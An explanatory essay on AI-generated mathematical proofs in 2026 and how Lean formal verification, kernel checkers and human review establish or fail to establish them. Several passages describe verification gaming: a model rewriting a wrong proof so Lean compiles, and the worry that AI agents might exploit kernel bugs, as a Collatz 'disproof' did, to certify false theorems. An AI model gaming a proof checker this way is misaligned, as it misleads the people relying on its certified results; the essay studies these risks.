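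OpenAI had also titled the non-sofic chapter "A counterexample to the soficity conjecture". According to The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*, Timothy Gowers doubts that many experts strongly believed all groups were sofic, and thinks "first example" is a better description. None of these complaints casts doubt on a theorem, and a formal proof doesn't help settle them.

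### Nielsen's objection to the Connes counterexample

The day after the August release, J. L. Nielsen of the University of Kansas argued that chapter 4 did not disprove Connes's rigidity conjecture. The conjecture is about when a group can be recovered from its von Neumann algebra, an algebra built from the group.

Different groups can have the same von Neumann algebra. For example, the four binary numbers 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a group under two kinds of addition. If we add digit by digit without carrying, any number added to itself gives 00. If we carry and drop any third digit, 01 + 01 = 10, so this is a different group. The two groups have the same von Neumann algebra because, for a finite group in which the order of addition doesn't matter, the algebra depends only on the number of elements.

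As Weisstein explains in *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture*, Alain Connes conjectured that different groups could not have the same algebra if they had two properties. The first, ICC, means that the group is infinite and every element except the identity has infinitely many conjugates. The second, Kazhdan's property (T), strongly restricts how the group can act on other spaces. OpenAI used binary carrying inside much larger groups to construct different groups with the same algebra. The constructed groups must have both properties to disprove the conjecture.

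Nielsen traced the construction through 37,000 lines of Lean code and concluded that one of the groups had neither property. 梦晨 (2026), in *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想！*, reports three explanations Nielsen offered for why Lean had accepted the proof anyway. OpenAI's definition of property (T) might differ from Kazhdan's, the proof might establish the property for only part of the group, or the group in the code might not be the one in the paper. Lean's kernel would not detect any of these problems, so the objection was worth investigating.

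But Nielsen did not show that any of them had occurred. The lemmas that establish the ICC property deal with a transformed version of the group. Whether they cover every element of the final group depends on how two parts of the code fit together, and Nielsen left that unresolved. Nielsen is much more confident in an abstract quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on the social network Mastodon, calling the disproof "invalid" and concluding that the conjecture "remains open".

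Nielsen also wrote the objection in Lean, and it compiled, but this doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong. If both Lean proofs were about the same group and used the same definitions, Lean would have accepted a contradiction. Unless the kernel is faulty, at least one proof must be about something other than what its author intended, and somebody has to read the definitions to find out which.

Nobody appears to have published a point-by-point reply to Nielsen. The best answer is that other people found different counterexamples, so the conjecture is false even if Nielsen is right about OpenAI's groups. Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity*, constructed a different pair of groups with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, and had a draft by 27 July, before OpenAI's release. Zhou also describes OpenAI's groups as having both properties, which contradicts Nielsen. *Two non-isomorphic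 ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras*, a paper on Anthropic's website, gives a third construction.

These papers have less formal support than OpenAI's. Zhou checked selected parts of the argument in Lean. *Lean Pool* (2026), an archive of formal proofs, lists a "conditional" formalisation of Zhou's result, meaning one that assumes something without proving it.

OpenAI's theorem also goes further than Zhou's, which gives only a pair of different groups with the same algebra. OpenAI's gives an infinite family, which answers Sorin Popa's question about whether only finitely many such groups can share an algebra. The evidence for the infinite family is still OpenAI's own formal proof and one favourable assessment, so a careful comparison of the proof's Lean definitions with the standard ones is worth doing.

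### Which Navier–Stokes problem OpenAI settled

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The problem is to determine whether a smoothly moving fluid in three dimensions can develop a singularity, where its velocity grows without bound in finite time.

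The Pioneer's *OpenAI's maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) reports that OpenAI proved a singularity can form when a smooth external force acts on the fluid. A proof of this kind counts as a solution under the official problem description from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize. But OpenAI's theorem doesn't settle whether a singularity can form without an external force, which is what many people would take "solving Navier–Stokes" to mean.

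About 10,000 AI agents working in parallel reached the result in 88 hours. OpenAI released a written proof and a Lean version, which it described as a formalisation of the results in the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* and found that parts of the Lean proof use different estimates and arguments.

### A wrong proof that became a correct one in Lean

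Bastounis and colleagues distinguish two tasks that people call autoformalisation. In the first, a theorem already has a correct formal statement, and the AI system succeeds if it writes any proof that Lean accepts. In the second, the system has to translate a whole text, including its definitions and arguments, without changing its meaning. Success at the first task does not show whether the original written proof was right.

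Their simplest example is the theorem that the polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote the following wrong proof.

1. The polynomial factors as (x − 1)(x + 1)².
2. Both factors are at least zero whenever x ≥ −1.
3. So p(x) is at least zero.

The first step is false. When x is 0, p(x) is 1 but the product is −1. The second step is also false, since x − 1 is negative for every x below 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), which proves the theorem because a square is never negative and x + 1 is at least zero.

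They gave the wrong proof to ChatGPT-6 Astra Ultra and asked for a Lean version that would compile. The model used the correct factorisation, and Lean accepted the result. A reader who saw only that the code compiled might think Lean had confirmed the original proof.

The model probably did what most users would want. This is a problem only if someone treats the compiled code as a check on the written argument. The problem is more likely when developers let a system revise its translation until Lean accepts it, because replacing a faulty argument counts as success as much as translating a good one does.

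### Four derivatives in the paper, five in Lean

The Navier–Stokes mismatch is subtler. Lemma 8.6 of OpenAI's paper concerns a smooth function F on a torus, here a square whose opposite edges are joined. Solving an equation turns F into a new function, and the lemma limits how rough the new function can be. To bound the new function's derivatives up to order m, the lemma uses the derivatives of F up to order m + 4. The closest estimate in the Lean code uses them up to order m + 5, so it assumes more and is weaker.

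We can see where the numbers come from by writing F as a sum of waves.

1. Solving the equation can multiply a wave of frequency k by an amount that grows in proportion to k.
2. Each extra derivative of F that we control divides our limit on that wave by about k.
3. In the paper, four extra derivatives more than make up for the one factor of k, and leave a limit of about 1/k³ for each wave.
4. There are roughly k waves with frequency close to k, so together they contribute about k × 1/k³ = 1/k². The sum of 1/k² over all frequencies is finite, so the estimate works.
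5. In Lean, five extra derivatives leave about 1/k⁴ for each wave, and the sum is again finite.

By this calculation, the paper's four derivatives are enough, though Lean has not checked that version. The Lean proof of the main theorem uses five, so the theorem doesn't need the stronger four-derivative estimate.

Bastounis and colleagues found a larger difference in a bound on the effect of pressure near the edge of a ball. The Lean bound includes a quantity that the paper's bound does not, and the Lean proof uses a different argument. They could not derive the paper's bound from the Lean version.

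None of this undermines the formal theorem. Lean has accepted a proof that a smooth external force can make the fluid break down, and Bastounis and colleagues agree that the theorem is therefore correct. They also state in a disclaimer that they are not alleging an error in OpenAI's written proof. They object that the Lean proof cannot establish whether every argument in OpenAI's paper is right.

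How much this difference matters depends on what the reader wants. In *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026) call a translation "statement-faithful" if it establishes the author's claim and "argument-faithful" if it also follows the author's route. A statement-faithful translation is enough for someone who wants to know whether a fluid can break down. A mathematician who wants to use Lemma 8.6 in another paper has to check the written proof or use the weaker estimate from the Lean code.

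### Can a program tell whether a translation is faithful?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully. They compare the task with the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given computer program will eventually stop. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem in every case. Faithful translation is even harder, because an imaginary machine that could solve the halting problem would still get some texts wrong.

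Whether a translation is faithful could depend on the halting problem. Suppose, to invent an example, that a text contains the words "let t be the step at which this program stops". If the program never stops, t is undefined. But Lean has a default for cases like this, as Eigner and colleagues point out. It gives the smallest member of an empty set of natural numbers the value 0. A definition of t can therefore compile whether or not the program stops, and we would have to know whether it stops to tell if the definition captures what the author meant.

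The result covers all possible texts, so it doesn't rule out checking a particular one. Programmers have proved that individual programs stop despite Turing's theorem, and mathematicians can likewise compare the formal statement of the Navier–Stokes theorem with the one in the paper. AI systems can help too. When Bastounis and colleagues asked ChatGPT-6 Astra Ultra about Lemma 8.6, it identified the missing derivative in under four minutes. No program can find every mismatch, but one that finds most would still be useful.

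Eigner and colleagues conclude that people have to stay involved in checking. The theorem alone doesn't establish this, since people cannot solve the halting problem either. A better reason is that an author can resolve an ambiguity by saying which meaning they intended. When a model wrote the text, somebody else has to take responsibility for choosing the meaning. OpenAI accepted responsibility for the correctness of the August papers.

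There is also practical evidence that AI systems mistranslate. Eigner and colleagues cite a 2026 project that translated 26 textbooks into Lean and relied mainly on other AI systems to check the meaning. Many of the formal statements were wrong. Two systems can misread a sentence in the same way, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. 梦晨 mentions an audit of five common Lean benchmarks that produced 4,833 findings, including theorems that were true only because they applied to nothing.

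### Six papers on the four-dimensional sphere

Six OpenAI papers dated 4 December 2026 disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which said that any smooth four-dimensional space that matches the ordinary sphere continuously must also match it smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) illustrates the difference with y = x³. This function matches the points of two lines continuously in both directions, but not smoothly, because its inverse, the cube root, has a vertical tangent at zero. The two lines can still be matched smoothly by y = x, whereas an "exotic" sphere has a continuous match with the ordinary sphere but no smooth one.

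OpenAI proved in two ways that such a sphere exists. The lead paper starts from Khovanov homology, which assigns an algebraic object to each link (a set of closed loops that may be knotted or tangled together), and uses this to derive an algebraic object for each four-dimensional space. If two spaces match smoothly, their objects must agree, so spaces whose objects differ cannot match smoothly. The second proof distinguishes the spaces by counting "monopoles", solutions to certain equations from physics. The Lean proof follows this second proof, so it confirms the lead paper's conclusion without checking any of its main argument.

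Morrison helped develop the "lasagna modules" that the lead paper uses, and was delighted to see them succeed (*The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, 2026). That approach has no Lean proof yet, so Morrison joked, "maybe it is nonsense!" Morrison has started a public project to formalise it and invited people to contribute, with or without AI systems.

The Lean theorem establishes that at least one exotic four-sphere exists, which is all that the disproof requires. It does not cover several other claims in the six papers:

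- the proof by Khovanov homology;
- the existence of infinitely many exotic four-spheres;
- the exact value, for an exotic four-sphere, of the Yamabe invariant, a number related to how the space can curve;
- the existence of a smoothly knotted two-dimensional sphere whose "knot group" is the same as that of an unknotted one;
- the companion results on how four-dimensional spheres combine and how to glue spaces together.

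Readers have little to compare for the main theorem, because OpenAI adapted its formal statement from Mathlib's version of the conjecture and then negated it, as Go Check Yourself (GCY) explains in *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026). The rest of the code runs to 327,902 lines and introduces many new definitions, which GCY plans to inspect. But a mistake in one of those definitions could not make the main theorem false, because the kernel has checked that the whole argument proves a statement written in Mathlib's terms. Axiom's classification of finite simple groups is harder to audit, since its final statement depends on new definitions of the sporadic groups.

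The intermediate definitions would matter to someone studying the particular sphere that OpenAI constructed. Specialists still need to read the papers to check the claims outside the Lean theorem, and OpenAI marked the release's review status as "unchecked".

### The October release

OpenAI had published far more papers in October 2026. Eigner and colleagues count 719 manuscripts in 372 families of related papers. About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. If each family has one main result, about 156 had a Lean proof and 216 did not. OpenAI warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

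So Lean had fully checked fewer than half of the main results, and some of the formal statements covered only part of what the paper claimed. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a study of the release, describes a counterexample to a conjecture of Irving Kaplansky. He conjectured that if ab = 1 then ba = 1, as with ordinary numbers, in any algebra made by combining a group with a system of numbers called a field. OpenAI constructed a group for which this fails. A theorem of Gábor Elek and Endre Szabó implies that the group is also non-sofic, but the Lean statement leaves that out, so a reader who wants this stronger conclusion has to rely on the earlier theorem as well as the formal proof.

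*Kaplansky's conjectures fail for torsion-free hyperbolic groups in positive characteristic* (2026), which reuses some of OpenAI's formal lemmas, makes such differences easy to find with a table that matches the paper's statements to their Lean versions and describes any changes. Lean proves the main theorem as stated. One supporting definition in Lean requires at least seven lines to meet at each point of a network, where the paper requires five. The change is harmless because every random network in the paper has more than seven at each point. The paper also identifies a lemma that the formal proof skips and explains how the proof avoids needing it.

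## The Riemann hypothesis: a proof checked by computer before anyone understood it

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. It consisted of 17.4 million lines of Lean. Readers could compare the code for OpenAI's theorems with a paper, but Alpöge released only code. The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), the people who maintain Lean and its library declared "full confidence" in the proof. Nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from start to finish.

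### What the hypothesis states

Primes become rarer among larger numbers. A number near x has roughly a 1 in ln(x) chance of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up these chances for every number from 2 to a million predicts about 78,627 primes. The true count is 78,498, an error of 129. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) describes the hypothesis as the claim that the error for primes up to n never gets much larger than the square root of n, which is 1,000 when n is a million.

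Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859 as a claim about the zeta function. When s is greater than 1, ζ(s) is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which are called the trivial zeros. The hypothesis is that every other zero has real part 1/2. A zero with real part 0.6 would sometimes push the error in the estimated number of primes up to n to around n to the power 0.6. For n = 10²⁰ that is about a trillion, while the hypothesis allows an error of roughly ten billion.

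David Hilbert put the Riemann hypothesis on his list of problems for the twentieth century, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a solution, according to Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve*. Aaronson notes that AI had already proved a weaker result: the real part of a non-trivial zero is always within 3/8 of 1/2. Even so, forecasters on Metaculus expected a full proof around 2035, Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

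Alpöge also proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which gives similar control over primes in sequences such as 7, 17, 27, 37 and so on. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that mathematicians often use that name for a claim about broader families of functions, which this proof does not cover.

### Why there was no paper

Alpöge posted a four-page note and an archive of 175,187 files. Volunteers who unpacked it counted about 819,000 theorems and lemmas and found almost no comments. In the note, he wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. He and Claude had drafted a version in ordinary prose, but it was more than 250,000 pages long, and he thought it would be wrong to publish something so unreadable.

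A few days later he called that figure a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the real length at 60,000 pages. A referee reading 50 pages a day would still need more than three years.

Anthropic had handled an earlier result about the zeta function in the usual order, with the paper first. By its account, Claude wrote the paper, then Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman studied it to understand what was new while Claude and another staff member worked on a Lean version. In November, Alpöge released the Lean version of the Riemann hypothesis proof first and promised to write the explanation later.

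The release came a day after Anthropic's stock-market debut, which made some people suspicious of the timing. Alpöge rejected the suspicion. His motives mattered less because readers didn't have to take his word for the proof.

### Does the formal statement say what is meant?

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard posted four questions on Xena for anyone judging AI-written Lean code. The first was whether the formal statement matches the ordinary one, and he gave this attempt at Fermat's last theorem as an example.

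```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The statement looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will still accept it as a meaningful statement, though nobody can prove it. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, because Lean will then accept the proof. Some Lean code doesn't attempt the advertised theorem at all. Buzzard counted about 38 such cases among the 290 OpenAI results that came with code.

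This question was easy to answer for the Riemann hypothesis, because Mathlib already contained a formal statement of it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that produced that statement. In words, it is that if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither a trivial zero nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The statement excludes s = 1 because the zeta function is undefined there and Lean assigns it an arbitrary value.

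The statement was written before the proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to make the proof easier. The same project proved Dirichlet's theorem on primes in sequences like the one above, and faulty definitions would have made that difficult. The Lean and Mathlib communities report that experts in both Lean and number theory had vetted the statement.

A reader who distrusts the definition of the zeta function can also turn to Robin's inequality, which is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis but involves only elementary ideas. According to Maier, volunteers proved it by combining Alpöge's theorem with existing Lean code. The inequality puts an upper limit on the sum of the divisors of every whole number above 5,040. The divisors of 10,080, for example, add up to 39,312, and the limit is about 39,877. If Mathlib's definition of the zeta function were wrong, it would be very surprising for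 the hypothesis to lead to the right inequality.

### Does the code compile, and does it prove that statement?

Buzzard's second question is whether the code compiles. For most projects this takes one command, but Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that compiling Alpöge's files took 21 hours on a powerful rented server. Compiling is also a security risk, because Lean source files can run programs while they compile. Buzzard warns that AI-written code could in theory delete a user's files, so he compiles it in a sandbox, cut off from the rest of the machine.

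Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled the archive first, followed by Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon, according to *Quanta Magazine* coverage described in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). Within a day dozens of people had compiled it, and their builds all exported the finished proof as the same file. One corrupted download or faulty computer could not explain that agreement.

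The third question is whether the code proves the statement that people have vetted. Suppose an author redefined the zeta function deep inside the library so that it had no zeros. The last line could still read `RiemannHypothesis`, and Lean would accept the proof, but it would not prove the Riemann hypothesis. An author could also assume the hard part as an axiom, or leave in `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Nobody can rule these out by reading 175,187 files, so people check with a program called comparator.

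1. Someone other than the author writes a short "challenge" file, which imports only Mathlib and states the theorem.
2. The program compares this statement with the one that the library proves, including every definition that either of them uses.
3. It lists the axioms behind the proof and rejects any that the challenge does not allow.
4. It passes the proof to one or more kernels.

The communities wrote such a file, and checks with comparator and a second tool both showed that the two statements were identical. The number theorist Rubinstein ran a separate check at the University of Waterloo, reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). It showed that Alpöge's five main theorems (one for the original hypothesis and four for the generalized version) depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

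### Could the proof exploit a fault in the kernel?

Buzzard's last question is about the kernel. If a bug in the kernel lets through even one contradiction, someone can use that contradiction to prove anything, because every statement follows from a contradiction.

This had happened four months earlier, when Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with help from AI, on 25 July 2026. The conjecture is that if we start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even, or tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd, we always reach 1. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains how the false proof got through. When the kernel processed a certain kind of definition, it built a simplified copy, and some parts of the original could drop out of the copy without being checked. The proof contained an invalid expression in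 one of those parts. Three days after Kumar published the proof, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour.

The false proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, a kernel that Chris Bailey wrote independently in another programming language. Nanoda checked the part that Lean's kernel had skipped, but a separate bug made it accept the invalid expression there. If two kernels each had a 1% chance of accepting a given false proof, and their faults were unrelated, the chance that both would accept it would be 1 in 10,000. This calculation fails when someone can search for a proof that exploits both bugs. Kumar thought the overlap was a coincidence, but could not rule out that the AI model had seen a report of nanoda's bug.

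Aaronson considered this sort of problem on the day of Alpöge's release. He thought a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit Lean's flaws to prove something false, but he saw no sign that this had happened here. He pointed out that several AI results had been withdrawn, but so far none that had a Lean certificate.

### A checker with its own proof

Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) that kernels needed more scrutiny in 2026 than before because AI models had become very good at finding bugs and were writing ever larger proofs. People began to wonder whether an AI agent with a hard theorem to prove might look for a kernel bug instead of a proof. Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to, but people did find a burst of bugs in Lean's kernel, in other Lean checkers and in other proof assistants.

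One response was to write more checkers, and a public collection now has 36 of them. Breitner wanted a checker with a proof that it could never accept a false theorem. In July he asked Claude to build one that would justify each step in set theory as it ran. It handled a good part of Mathlib but was too slow to be practical. Its successor, con-leche, has one general proof that covers everything it will ever accept. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision.

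The proof translates Lean into set theory. Each statement becomes a set, and a proof of the statement becomes a member of that set. A contradiction becomes the empty set, which has no members. Con-leche accepts only what fits this translation, so it can never accept a proof of a contradiction. The general proof also makes con-leche practical to use, because the program doesn't have to produce a new justification for every step. It checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

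A correct program can still give a wrong answer if the compiler that prepares it for the computer has a bug. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, another programming language, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same method. The two programs rely on different compilers, which are unlikely to share a bug. Lean began shipping both programs in October, about five weeks before Alpöge needed them.

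The Lean and Mathlib communities checked the Riemann proof with Lean's own kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several independent checkers. They ran these on an inert export, a file that lists the finished definitions and proof steps but contains no programs to run. Using the export mattered because Maier found that some of Alpöge's code skips the checks Lean normally makes before a proof reaches the kernel. The Collatz proof had used the same way around those checks.

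Some of the slowest runs had not finished when the communities made their announcement, and Buzzard was waiting for one of them. Lean's kernel had already accepted every file one at a time, and four other kernels had accepted the export, so the remaining runs were an additional precaution. On 26 November Rubinstein finished a stricter check on a much shorter proof of the same five theorems. Comparator confirmed the statements, and all six kernels it used accepted the proof.

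### What remains to be trusted

Someone who believes the theorem on the strength of these checks still relies on several things.

- Mathlib's definitions have to mean what mathematicians mean by them.
- The version of set theory behind con-leche has to be consistent. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so some assumption like this is unavoidable.
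- Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is sound. If that kernel has an undiscovered bug, and Claude's proof happens to depend on it, con-leche could have a fault too.
- Compilers, processors, and the programs that export and compare proofs have to work properly, or at least not fail in ways that hide the same error from every checker.
- The people who reported these results have to be honest and competent. A doubtful reader can now repeat the work: Jay reports that the shorter proof compiles in one to two hours on a machine with 12 cores and 24 gigabytes of memory.

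None of these looks like a serious reason for doubt. Maier quotes Sutherland as telling Scientific American that the chance that "anything is fishy here is approximately zero".

### Tao's scale of digestion

On the day of the release, Terence Tao listed three new AI-assisted results in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026), ordered by how well people had "digested" them. The first is a theorem about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no internal friction. Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu proved, in a paper that people can read, that the motion of such a fluid can break down in finite time.

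The second problem was Navier–Stokes without an external force, which OpenAI's September theorem had left open. Alpöge and Buckmaster proved that a singularity can form in this case too. Their strategy is clear. A computer finds an approximate solution that repeats its shape on smaller and smaller scales, and rigorous estimates show that an exact solution lies close to it. Tao called the paper technically readable but thought it still needed a professional write-up.

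Tao ranked the three results by how well people understand them, and put the Riemann proof last because it existed only in Lean. All three have Lean proofs, so a reader has no reason to think the third is less likely to be true than the first. He expected mathematicians to need some time to digest it, but noted that they at least had a human author to ask. Asking Alpöge will help most with the overall strategy, which he worked out with Claude, and less with the technical parts that he has not mastered.

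Other number theorists were impressed and keen to start studying the proof. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes Sutherland as saying there was "much work to be done to understand the mathematical details". Filippo Nuccio told *Quanta* that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, which suggests that no single specialist could explain all of it. Aaronson thought mathematicians would be satisfied only once they could reconstruct the ideas for themselves, and that this would probably take years.

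### What people had learned about the argument by December

Alpöge started from a method of Stepanov's for a simpler version of the hypothesis, about curves over finite number systems. The method counts the points on a curve by building a polynomial that is zero many times at each of them. The polynomial (x − 1)³, for example, is zero three times at x = 1. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it is zero ten times at every point on the curve, the curve has at most 100 points.

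Ordinary whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero. Maier reports that Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating one with a chain of "theta lifts", each of which turns a highly symmetric function on one group into a highly symmetric function on another. The number of lifts grows like the square root of the range of primes under study, so a range of a million would need around 1,000 lifts.

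An online atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into three stages.

1. Take a weighted count of the primes up to x and subtract its expected value. For any small number ε, the proof finds a combination of such differences that stays below x to the power 1/2 + 9ε throughout certain ranges. Each range runs from some number Y to Y to the power 3/2, and Y can be as large as we like.
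2. A zero with real part 0.6 would make the combination grow roughly like x to the power 0.6, which is too fast. With ε = 0.001, for instance, the limit is x to the power 0.509. The same reasoning excludes any zero with real part above 1/2.
3. Non-trivial zeros come in mirrored pairs, so a zero with real part 0.4 would require another with real part 0.6. Since stage 2 excludes the second, the first cannot exist either.

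The last two stages use well-understood mathematics, and the atlas's Lean code confirms that they work if we assume stage 1. Almost all the difficulty is in stage 1, which uses the theta lifts.

Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the proof with help from three AI systems. The second draft, dated 22 November, has 265 pages. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen assumptions stated in the language of classical number theory, none of which it fully proves. A number theorist can now see what the Lean code has to establish, but not yet how it does so.

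Other volunteers tried to shrink the code. Jay reports that they found the final argument in 6.6% of it, while the rest builds the tools, many of them established theories that Mathlib lacked. Deleting unused code removed at most 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released a complete rewrite, made with Claude, in two editions. One has about 300,000 lines of code, with notes to guide a reader, and the other has about 76,000.

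Jay suggests that the shorter edition corresponds to a paper of under 1,300 pages, an estimate scaled down from the 250,000-page figure that Alpöge called a joke. Starting from 60,000 pages, the same scaling gives about 310. Neither number is reliable, because Sernau's team wrote that edition to be as short as possible and a paper would have to explain what the code compresses. A person posted their own 940-page draft proof on the same day as Alpöge's, and within hours readers using AI models reported problems in it.

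### Is a certificate enough?

People who only need the theorem to be true have the strongest reason to be satisfied with a certificate. Thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis without depending on why it holds, and a correct proof removes that assumption whether or not anyone can follow it. Thomas Hales, who turned to formal proof after referees gave up checking his work, takes a similar view more broadly. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026), he writes that he cares most about the consistency of mathematics and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization".

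Understanding a proof is also a less reliable test of its truth than it feels. Specialists who understood Walter's work on finite simple groups missed its error for 40 years. After six kernels had accepted the Riemann proof, an expert telling us that it made sense would add very little to our confidence.

The case for explanation starts from Thurston's view that mathematicians want proofs for the sake of human understanding. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, argues that mathematicians could use proofs as a proxy for understanding because a person who found one had usually understood something new. Proofs stop being a reliable proxy when a machine can produce them alone. Sanderson wants universities to give credit for a "motivated explanation", as they have for proofs of open problems.

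Alpöge expects his method to extend beyond Dirichlet L-functions, but the certificate doesn't show whether it will. To find out, someone has to know which steps depend on special features of those functions. Taylor and his colleagues could extend Wiles's argument because they knew how it worked.

A certificate might even make explanation less likely. In September, Tao (2026) worried that an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem could "contaminate" it as a source of further advances. Engineers already simulate fluids well and have little need for an exact answer. Much of the problem's value therefore lay in the ideas people would develop while trying to solve it, and they have less reason to try once the answer is known.

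The first weeks after the Riemann proof give some evidence against this worry. People began mapping the argument at once, and the certificate helped by letting Sernau's team discard more than 99% of the code and still be sure that the rest proved the same theorem. Mathematicians who simplify a paper have no such protection against cutting something essential. But the Riemann hypothesis was the most famous problem in mathematics, and few other theorems will attract as many volunteers.

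The certificate is enough reason to believe the theorem, but mathematicians still have to work out most of what they would have hoped to learn from a proof.

### How many people had to understand it

Before mathematicians accepted the proof, a few experts had to understand the one-sentence formal statement and the definitions behind it, but nobody had to understand the whole proof.

Everyone else relied on people whose expertise was mostly in software and logic. They included the volunteers who wrote and reviewed Mathlib, the programmers who wrote the kernels, and those who compiled the code and ran the comparisons. Few of them needed to know what a theta lift is. Hardwig's chain of trust, which should end with a person, ends here with a file that no one has read in full, though anyone with a suitable computer can recheck it.

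## Physics and materials science: AI results without a formal proof

A formal certificate covers only a mathematical statement, so it cannot establish which compound a powder contains. Materials scientists have to measure the powder and interpret the measurements. Theoretical physicists work more like mathematicians, but a correct derivation from the wrong equations still gives a wrong result. In materials science, a few specialists found that dozens of reported discoveries were probably known compounds. In a test of physics calculations, the specialists themselves made some of the mistakes.

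### The A-Lab's 41 new compounds

In November 2023, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* that their robotic laboratory at Berkeley, the A-Lab, had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 attempted. They chose targets that the Materials Project, a database of calculated crystal structures, labels "theoretical". The label means the compound is missing from the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, a catalogue of known crystals with about 200,000 entries.

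According to *Generative design of inorganic materials* (2026), language models trained on published papers proposed the recipes. Robots mixed and heated the powders, then measured how each product scattered X-rays. An algorithm used the X-ray pattern to work out what the robots had made, and the system suggested a better recipe if the target was missing. With some human help, the group made two more compounds, for a total of 43.

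### How an X-ray pattern identifies a compound

A crystal repeats the same arrangement of atoms, so its atoms lie in evenly spaced layers. X-rays that reflect off these layers reinforce one another at some angles and cancel at others. If the layers are a distance d apart and X-rays of wavelength λ strike them at an angle θ to the layers, the reflections first reinforce one another when 2d sin θ = λ, and the detector records a peak at the angle 2θ. The spacing of the layers can be calculated from the positions of the peaks. The heights of the peaks depend on which atoms the layers contain, because atoms with more electrons scatter X-rays more strongly.

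Chemists often analyse a powder by Rietveld refinement. They guess the structure and calculate the diffraction pattern it would produce. A program then adjusts details such as the spacing and positions of the atoms until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. The program can improve a guess, but it doesn't test structures that nobody has suggested.

For one of the targets, Mg₃NiO₄, a single small X-ray peak distinguishes the predicted crystal from a well-known mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide. In the predicted crystal, magnesium and nickel atoms have fixed places, and layers with nickel alternate with layers without it. The nickel layers are about 4.2 ångströms apart (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), so X-rays with the usual laboratory wavelength of 1.54 ångströms should produce a peak at 21.1°. In the mixture, the two metals share the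 same places at random. All the layers are therefore alike on average, and reflections from the layers in between cancel that peak.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues found no peak at 21.1° in the A-Lab's diffraction pattern (*Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, 2024). The repeating distance in the crystal also pointed to a random mixture of magnesium and nickel atoms. That distance is 4.214 ångströms in magnesium oxide and 4.172 in nickel oxide, so a mixture with three magnesium atoms for each nickel atom should have a distance of about ¾ × 4.214 + ¼ × 4.172 = 4.2035 ångströms. The A-Lab group's own structure file gives 4.2031.

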